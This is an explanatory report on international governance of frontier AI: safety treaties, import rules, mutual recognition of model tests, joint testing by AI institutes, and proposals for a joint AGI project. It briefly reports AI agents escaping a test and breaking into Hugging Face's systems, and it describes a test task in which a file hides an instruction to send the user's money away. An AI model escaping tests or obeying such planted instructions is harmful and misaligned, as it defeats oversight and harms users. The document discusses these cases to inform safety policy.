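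Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, their security against theft and their management of risk. The safety institutes or other public bodies would test the models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could do the audits of security and risk management, which are already common in industries such as nuclear power. The developer would have to convince the institutes that its model did not pose an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If the institutes decided that it did, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused. Because a pause would depend on what auditors found in a particular model, states could sign the treaty without first agreeing that AI in general is too dangerous to develop.

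But auditors cannot yet make that judgement reliably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. An institute would often have to decide on a very costly pause using such evidence. Anthropic gave the ambiguity of these tests as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

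National loyalties would make it harder to decide whether to halt a company's work. An institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to accept its results, much as European and American aviation regulators accept many of each other's approvals. The American institute would then have to decide whether to halt an American company while Chinese companies kept working. Both it and the Chinese authorities would be tempted to be lenient with their own companies. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

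The treaty covers more than the certification scheme. It would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models. Several other proposals would let an international laboratory build models that nobody else could, but the treaty makes no such exception. Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China to be effective. Their list of provisions includes no trade penalty for countries that stay out or cheat, although they consider trade one of the most promising incentives. The two proposals fit together fairly well. The treaty's audits and pauses could serve as the standard, and the certification scheme's import rule could be the penalty for not meeting it.

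### What governments had signed by November 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on 21 September 2026, during the week of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

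The statement calls for companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. UN members would explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability levels. These proposals resemble the certification scheme without the import rule. The statement does not directly propose slowing AI down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

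Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. South Africa and Kenya also signed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. Two days before the launch, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

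None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency, names no capability thresholds and makes no test compulsory. The statement calls for mandatory testing, but only governments can require it, and those that signed did not promise to do so. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but said that the urgency required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

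France took the next step on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting declaration, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. Macron said the participants had also agreed to share warnings of serious incidents and to make developers more responsible.

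Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signing companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Two leading American developers have therefore accepted commitments that their government has not, and no other signatory can enforce them in the United States.

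Governments had promised more than this before. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. The Paris Call, more than two years later, still had no such thresholds. Fewer countries signed it than had signed the looser September statement, with Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore all missing. Some may have had no chance to join, so their absence doesn't prove they objected, but governments had not yet agreed on a floor.

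The EU's AI Act, which applies the same duties across 27 countries, is still the closest thing to a binding floor. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Military AI

The certification scheme leaves out AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Governments fear a rival's military AI more than its chatbots, so the scheme appears to omit the most dangerous part of the race. National laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it examined. Governments often regulate this work through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot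 tell whether any rules exist.

Trager and colleagues reply that private companies build most frontier models. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also think states can agree on civilian rules much sooner than on arms control, which tends to be slow and often fails. Finally, armed forces depend on civilian technology and suppliers, so safer civilian models should make military systems more reliable. Inspectors could also later use what they had learned from inspecting companies to monitor military projects.

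These are good reasons to start with civilian AI. An army that adapts a commercial model gets one that has already passed the civilian tests, and the floor would cover accidents in a company's laboratory during training. But the military exemption becomes more attractive as the civilian rules get stricter. A government could take over a promising project and call it military to free it from the floor, a form of leakage that doesn't require moving the work abroad.

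Trade penalties are also less effective against military motives. Under the import rule, a country does only 0.5 better by being careful than by being careless. If the security benefit of being ahead is larger than that, carelessness is again the better choice unless the country also loses exports. If being ahead is worth 5, the country would have to lose more than 4.5 in exports, almost half of what its developer earns. A developer that sells mainly at home or to its own army may not have that much export income to lose.

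The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids this gap by covering military models, but its supporters would then have to persuade the American and Chinese armed forces to accept audits. Scholefield and colleagues propose checking compliance by tracking chips and inspecting data centres, which would reveal to a rival that a large project existed but not whether it was safe. States that would not show outsiders their military models might still agree to these checks.

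### Goods made with uncertified AI

In its full form, the import rule would require any AI that contributed to developing a product to come from a certified country. A customs officer can see where a ship was registered, but nobody can tell from a finished car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Millions of products could soon fail the test, and their makers might not know it. A factory in a certified country could also download an open model from an uncertified country and sell its goods at home, without them ever crossing a border.

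Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to timber, where buyers face a similar problem because sustainably harvested wood looks like any other. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies every company that handles the wood, from the forest to the shop, and certified companies trade it only with one another. Developers could mark digital files to show where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. This might work for a model that one company sells to another, but it would do little to show which model helped write a page of code.

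Members could apply the rule more narrowly than Trager and colleagues propose, by banning the sale of uncertified models and of online access to them but exempting cars and other ordinary goods. Most of the 4 that a careless developer takes from a careful one presumably comes from selling its models and services, so a narrow ban would remove much of the reward for carelessness. Regulators would also have far fewer sellers to watch. The ban on chip exports would not raise this monitoring problem, because chips are physical objects that come from few suppliers.

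A narrow ban would also be easier to defend in a trade dispute. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules would allow the restrictions, because those rules let governments act to protect life, health and essential security. But a measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or be disguised protectionism. A government would have a stronger case for refusing a rival's AI models because the rival did not test them than for refusing the rival's cars because a designer had used a chatbot.

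### A floor that is too low

States that disagree about the danger of AI may be able to agree only on weak rules. Suppose the floor requires half the precautions in the payoff example, so that it costs each developer 1 and halves the harm each one causes. If both countries just meet it, each gets 6.5. That is better than the 5 each gets when both are careless, but the increase is only half of the possible gain.

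Neither country would have a good reason to go beyond the floor. Both would be certified, so their developers could sell in each other's markets and the import rule would no longer protect the more careful one. A developer that took the remaining precautions alone would spend another 1 and perhaps lose 2 in business, while its own country would avoid only 1.25 of harm. The race would therefore continue above the floor. A floor that required only tests developers already ran would achieve nothing.

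Supporters can answer that a low floor could be raised later. The IAIO would revise its standards regularly, and the institutes under the treaty could change its threshold without a new treaty. Meanwhile, countries would build up regulators able to enforce stricter rules. This answer is plausible if the main obstacle to stricter rules is inexperience or a lack of reliable tests. But a powerful member that wants weak rules because they help its companies can obstruct the revision as it obstructed the original standard.

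A smaller group of like-minded countries could instead adopt strict rules among themselves while a weaker floor applied to everyone. Trager and colleagues think such a club would be quicker to set up and its members more willing to share information, but that countries outside it would be less inclined to accept its standards. The club avoids weak rules by leaving out the countries that insist on them, and one of those may be the rival its members are racing.

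A floor could also set strict rules for a few dangers and leave the rest unregulated. Even the great powers share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and keeping powerful weapons away from small groups. China and the United States might therefore accept demanding tests of whether an AI system would help someone make biological weapons, while refusing any limit on AI that writes software or plans military operations. Such a floor would leave much of the race intact, but neither country could get ahead by skipping those tests.

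## The case for recognising each other's safety rules

To set a multinational floor, governments must agree on one set of rules, which they have not yet managed to do. Mutual recognition is less demanding because each state keeps its own law and only has to accept some of another's safety work.

Some safety testing already overlaps. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. If more governments want the same tests, the cost and delay will grow.

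### Results, testing bodies and rules

Recognition can cover anything from a single test report to a whole body of regulation, as the consumer group TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) explains. For AI, a state could recognise another state's test results, testing bodies or rules.

Suppose an institute in country A measures how much a model helps a novice grow a virus. If country B recognises A's test results, it accepts the measurement but decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to sell. B then doesn't have to repeat an experiment that may take weeks and need rare specialists. It has to trust that A ran this particular test properly, and can check the records.

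If B recognises testing bodies in A, it authorises a laboratory there to test models against B's rules and accepts its certificates. A developer in A can then have its models tested at home, and B needs fewer testers of its own. But B has to trust the laboratory in cases B will never check, and trust A to supervise it.

Recognising rules as equivalent saves developers the most work, because a model that is lawful in country A is also lawful in country B, so they follow only one set of rules. It also needs the most trust, because B relies on A's legislature and regulator, including whoever runs them after the next election. The Illinois Senate's text relies on federal rules in a similar way, but Illinois voters help elect Congress, whereas B's voters have no vote in A's elections.

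### One model in two countries

Suppose a developer in state A wants to sell a new model in state B. A's institute tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network, and whether its developer could lose control of it. The institute then sends B a file that identifies the exact version of the model and describes the tests, their settings, the scores and the safeguards in use. The model's weights stay with the developer.

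B can accept the file and allow the model to be sold. It can also spot-check the file by repeating a few tests over a secure connection to the model. If the results differ, or the file leaves out a danger that B cares about, B can refuse. If the full tests take six weeks and a spot check takes one, the developer keeps five weeks of its lead that it would otherwise lose in B.

B's approval covers only the version that A tested, so A has to send a new file if the developer retrains the model or removes a filter. If B later finds the model dangerous, it can withdraw its approval. If A's institute missed something it should have caught, B can stop accepting A's files altogether. B can order a company to stop offering a model online, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

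A spot check also depends on access, which A's government may restrict. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If Britain had recognised American results, it could have used them in the meantime but had no way to check them.

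### What recognition offers

Two regulators can sign a recognition agreement without founding a body like the International AI Organization, and others can join later. Foreign inspectors don't need a copy of a model's weights. Countries can also keep laws that reflect different values. The EU could keep requiring summaries of training data, and China could keep policing political content, while both accepted the same test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

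Recognition gives developers quicker and cheaper access to foreign markets. In the payoff example, safety costs each developer 2. If 0.5 of that goes on repeating tests for foreign regulators, recognition cuts the cost to 1.5. A developer would still gain 3 by skipping safety, down from 3.5, so cheaper testing does not stop the race.

If each country also bans the sale of untested models, as under the import rule, being careful is better by 1, compared with 0.5 if developers still had to repeat the tests. Most of the improvement comes from the ban, which a country can impose without an agreement. Recognition makes the ban cheaper for developers that comply and probably easier for governments to defend.

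### Moving to the most lenient regulator

Recognition works only if both states already have adequate rules. If one state requires no tests, it may have no results to send to the other. If its tests are weak, a state that recognises them also lets poorly tested models into its own market.

Recognition can even reduce safety. Suppose states A and B accept each other's rules as equivalent, but A's precautions cost a developer 2 while B's cost 1 and prevent only half as much harm. A developer in A can move to B, save 1 and still sell in A. Before the agreement, A could require every model sold there to meet its rules. Now it loses developers and gets less safety, so it has a reason to weaken its rules to match B's.

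Recognising testing bodies carries less of this risk, because a laboratory in B would have to test against A's rules. Developers could still look for the least thorough laboratory. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar problem, in which governments license private regulators and AI companies choose among them. A high-quality regulator spends more on staff and tools and sometimes catches unsafe companies, while a low-quality one catches none. If the government cannot tell them apart and pays them equally, low-quality regulators make more profit.

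Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch may not help either. In the model, companies can see how thorough a regulator is, and many behave well under a thorough one, so it collects few bounties. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Governments differ from private regulators, since they don't depend on fees and their own citizens suffer if they approve a dangerous AI model. But B would still be wise to judge A's institute by the unsafe models it misses rather than by how many it rejects.

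### A common minimum and a right to withdraw

The usual remedy is for states to agree on minimum safety rules that every recognised regime must meet, while each state keeps the right to stop recognising a partner. If the minimum requires the full precautions in the example, a developer no longer saves anything by moving to B. The right to withdraw recognition gives B a reason to enforce its rules, because its developers could lose their easy access to A's market.

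Recognition complements a multinational safety floor, meaning a common minimum standard, but cannot replace one. It gives developers a simple way to show several governments that they meet the floor. With a floor, governments do not need to compare every pair of legal systems. Ten states that each assess the other nine make 90 assessments, while a single body that certifies each state against a common standard makes only ten.

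In September 2026 OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Such standards could make test results easier to compare, but two governments that measure a danger in the same way can still disagree about how much of it to allow.

The right to withdraw is also weaker against the country with the best models. A small country that stopped recognising American tests could cut its businesses off from tools they rely on, while American developers would lose few customers. A threat to withdraw is more credible from a market as large as the EU.

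### The EU-US agreement of 1998

In June 1997, the United States and the European Community finished negotiating a mutual recognition agreement covering telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the inspection of medicine factories, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice in the Federal Register (1998). The *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* required recognition to give each side as much assurance as its own procedures did. Authorities on each side could appoint, monitor, suspend or remove testing bodies.

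For most of these products each side kept its own rules. A European laboratory could certify that a telephone met American requirements, so the maker did not need a second round of tests in the United States. This worked well for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility but failed for electrical safety, because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving laboratories itself. The EU eventually suspended that part of the agreement. The part on medical devices never came fully into operation.

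Mutual recognition succeeded where testers could settle most questions with measuring instruments and a mistake was unlikely to kill anyone. It was harder for medicines. The FDA and its European counterparts had three years to decide whether each other's factory inspections were equivalent to their own, and they missed the deadline.

Progress came only after 2012, when Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors. From 2014 American officials observed European authorities auditing one another's inspectorates. The two sides rewrote the medicines part of the agreement in 2017, and the FDA recognised inspectorates in eight EU countries that November. It added the others as it finished assessing them, and had recognised all 28 by July 2019, 21 years after the two sides signed the original agreement.

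Even now the FDA can inspect a European factory itself, and each side decides separately whether a medicine is safe and effective. AI institutes might likewise accept each other's audits of a company's security against theft long before they accept each other's judgement that a model is safe. But if recognition also took 21 years, it would come far too late to affect the current race.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

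Aviation shows how regulators can rely on each other's work once they trust each other. Under a US-EU agreement in force since 2011, the regulator in an aircraft maker's home territory certifies a new design, and the other regulator reviews selected parts before approving it too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month, relying largely on the FAA's findings.

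A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. An international panel of regulators concluded later in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, so European regulators, in relying on the FAA, had also been relying partly on Boeing.

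EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then reviewed the design and flew its own tests. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with some conditions of its own. EASA also said it would do more of its own checks on later American designs, but the agreement stayed in force.

So the right to withdraw worked, but only after the second crash, and European regulators had let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first. A frontier model used by millions of people could do damage much faster. Aviation regulators can also focus their closest checks on the new parts of a familiar aircraft, whereas AI developers often cannot tell which abilities of a new model have changed until someone tests it.

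Delegation is a danger for AI too, because if A's institute bases its approval on the developer's own tests, every country that recognises the approval is trusting the developer. B should ask who ran each test and keep enough experts of its own to understand the answer. Keeping these experts reduces the savings from recognition, but without them B could not run a spot check or know when to withdraw its recognition.

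### Joint tests by AI institutes

Public AI institutes have begun the technical work that recognition would need. The UK and the United States agreed in 2024 to develop a common approach to testing, according to TIME's *U.S., U.K. Will Partner to Safety Test AI*. That November, several governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed a change of name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

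The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported on its first joint test, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test and 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. After sharing their code and records, the teams traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long it allowed the answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. If the legal pass mark had been 92 per cent, the model would have passed in the United States but failed in Singapore until the score was corrected.

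On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 for the British team, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 82.7 for the Americans, who had spent more time improving their instructions to the model and had it reason step by step. This matters for mutual recognition because a low score on a test of a dangerous skill makes a model look safe. An institute that put less effort into drawing out models' abilities would tend to clear more of them, even if it didn't intend to be lenient.

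A second exercise compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as reading a file that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A safe agent would ignore or refuse the instruction and finish the task.

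UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of two AI agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely in about 57 per cent of tasks and the other in about 35 per cent. The institutes also tried using two other models as graders. These models disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. A government that receives a foreign test result therefore needs to know who or what graded it.

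In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do. Seah and colleagues stress that the exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and the small set of models and tasks provides little evidence about agents in general.

In July 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If institutes follow it, they should avoid many of the differences that appeared in 2024. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

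Secrecy will still make some results hard to check. Canada's institute favours openness about testing methods but would withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons. The signatories of the Paris Call promised to put only non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, in standard formats, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments are least likely to publish the tests that matter most for public safety, so recognition would need a confidential channel between institutes.

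Two institutes can also agree on a result that poorly predicts how a model will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings of the test. Sharing results saves money but doesn't solve this problem. If every country relied on one institute's test, they would all miss the faults it missed, whereas several institutes working separately might notice different ones.

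### What the law accepts so far

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of the EU's own approved testing bodies if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The article is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 39*), which are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. The Act defines the assessments these bodies carry out as checks against the high-risk requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 39*).

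Article 39 does not cover the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are in a different chapter. Even for high-risk systems, it recognises only foreign testers, who would apply European law, and not foreign rules.

No state appears to accept another's frontier safety test as legally sufficient. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by voluntary agreement with developers, so there is no legal requirement that a foreign test could meet. The same is largely true of federal testing in the United States. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, suggests that even the United States and China could approve standards for accepting AI assessments locally (Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). Before accepting a foreign test in place of its own, any of these governments would have to make a frontier safety test compulsory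 and decide what counts as passing.

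## The case for one joint project

A multinational floor and mutual recognition both let rival developers keep competing but try to make each of them careful. Under a joint project, the members' developers would have no reason to compete with each other, because they would all work on a single programme.

### How merging removes the reason to race

The two countries in the payoff example could merge their developers and share the results equally. If the joint project is careful, it earns 20 and spends 4 on safety, leaving each country with 8. If it is careless, it saves the 4 but causes 10 in harm, as two careless developers would, leaving each country with 5. When the developers are separate, carelessness is profitable because it takes 4 in business from a careful rival. The joint project has no rival, so its members would choose care without a fine or an import ban.

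A joint project also removes its members' fear of falling behind each other. If they all receive the same model on the same day, none can get ahead by finishing first.

A merger could also lengthen the members' lead over everyone else. If combining chips and researchers extended a 6-month lead to 10 months, the project could spend 8 months on a safety measure and still be 2 months ahead, as long as its closest rival did not speed up in response.

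### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a joint project in unusual detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

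The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could buy in later, and so could large companies. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. He admits that the founders don't represent most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept a wider group.

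Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Later members and companies could buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that keep the project's rules. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its behaviour, and when to release it. The United States could block any of them, because everyone else would hold only 48 per cent of the votes.

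However, the check on American power is weaker than it looks. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all of these and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then stop it from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that rule.

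Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit for a training run at 10^27 arithmetic operations, ten times the Illinois threshold, and members could exceed it only with the project's approval. Countries that stayed out of the project but kept to the same limit, and did not attack its members, would be "in good standing". They would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10 per cent. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with any country that broke the limit.

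Half of the reserved shares would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. China has a little under a fifth of the world's people, so if every country qualified, China would receive roughly 1 per cent of the project in return for giving up frontier development. It could buy more shares by joining.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for a lead long enough to pause later. He expects most of the useful safety work to come once AI systems can do research themselves, so a month of delay then would help more than a month now.

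Two safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. First, half the computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Second, the founders would encrypt the model's weights, divide them among themselves and decrypt them only if six agreed. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, which would let any six of nine holders recover a secret while five could learn nothing. He doubts that the United States would accept the shared switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

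The plan would end racing among the founding states and among their companies. It would end the race between the United States and China only if China joined or accepted the terms for staying out.

### How the first Intelsat worked

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes why the United States chose to work with other countries. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that if nobody else acted first, AT&T would build a network that served only rich countries. Kennedy announced plans for a global system in May 1961, and in August 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other countries.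 The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Joining Intelsat gave them free access to its inventions and technical data, a return on their investment, and a say in how the system worked.

Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members together could never hold more than 17 per cent, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some European votes were necessary. If members failed to agree on a budget, contract or launch for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5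 per cent, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most matters.

These favourable terms were temporary. The United States got them quickly by promising to renegotiate later, when it expected to be weaker. The new talks began in 1969, the year the network reached every inhabited continent, and the resulting terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the United States at 40 per cent of the votes and required COMSAT to hand over management of the system by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems, which the first agreement had ruled out. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade before regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

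So a leading country once accepted limits on its control of a strategic technology, and it reached the first agreement within two years. MacAskill's plan copies the temporary terms by requiring members to renegotiate within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But in the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges the possibility that AGI will instead make the leading country stronger, which would give that country less reason to give up votes when members renegotiate.

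MacAskill and Hadshar point to other differences. Armed forces ran their own satellite systems, but AGI itself would have major military uses, so governments would be warier of sharing it. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, while private companies own almost all advanced AI chips. The United States also depends more on its allies now, because TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives other countries more bargaining power, but it could also slow negotiations.

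Intelsat could also tolerate a competitor. The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, but even a large Intersputnik would only have taken customers and influence from Intelsat's members. A second AI project that skips precautions could harm every country, so a joint AI project, unlike Intelsat, needs a way to stop its rivals.

### A laboratory shared by the United States and China

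*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two main rivals, the United States and China, develop AI together in one lab. The proposal first appeared in Lawfare, and the legal research institute LawAI also published it.

Supporters of a joint project argue that disarmament suits missiles better than AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicine, science and growth it might bring. Because a model can be copied at almost no cost, the leading country could share its own and let the other side catch up. The difficulty is trust, since a country that promised to share its best model could secretly keep it and share a worse one.

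Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly own the best AI laboratory in the world. It might combine OpenAI with DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a model is worth far less to a country that can run only a few copies of it. In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they suggest two chief executives, one from each country, and equal shares of control and profit.

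That article compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly run, but two runners on the starting line should call the race off. The comparison supports a joint laboratory only if the two countries are nearly level. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were about 7 months behind on average, and the American chip rule of November 2026 should widen the gap if it works. An American government that believes it is well ahead could accept Goldstein and Salib's reasoning and keep racing. Giving China an equal share of computing power would also require the government to reverse its chip policy.

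If the joint laboratory stayed ahead, the United States and China would have no reason to race each other, but Google, Anthropic and Alibaba could still race the laboratory. Goldstein and Salib propose no ban on other frontier developers and rely on government funding, which would have to be very large, to keep the laboratory ahead. They recognise that each country would also suspect the other of racing in secret. They think openness about only the very best models could be enough, because the most powerful systems need industrial sites too large to hide easily.

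### A CERN for AI and a world monopoly

Many European proposals are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together, but they differ widely. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count of 14 prominent proposals, which range from an institute that tests models to a laboratory that builds them.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a project that would begin with the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted countries such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Their governments would keep final control. *CERN for AI*, from the same think tank (there named the International Center for Future Generations), focuses mainly on Europe's lag behind the United States and China, and proposes giving Europe enough computing power to build its own frontier models.

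Such a laboratory would not end the rivalry among allies or the one between the United States and China. Europe has few frontier developers to merge, so the laboratory would mostly add another. It might not get close enough to the leaders to affect the race. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. According to the LessWrong post, such a laboratory would remain two or three generations behind unless the leaders pause.

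Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that MAGIC be the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and would make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. They would also withhold AI chips, and the equipment to make them, from countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Its laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its most sensitive computers cut off from the internet.

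Unlike today's companies, MAGIC would first try to build models that were provably safe but no more capable than existing ones. It would make them more capable only after that, and slowly, and it would stop if it could not prove a model safe. Commercial developers could not take this approach without falling behind competitors that went ahead.

The project would be open to every country, with the United States and China as possible sponsors, so it could end rivalry both among allies and between the two powers. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to it, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first impose their own bans, then turn them into a treaty.

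### Who would control the project

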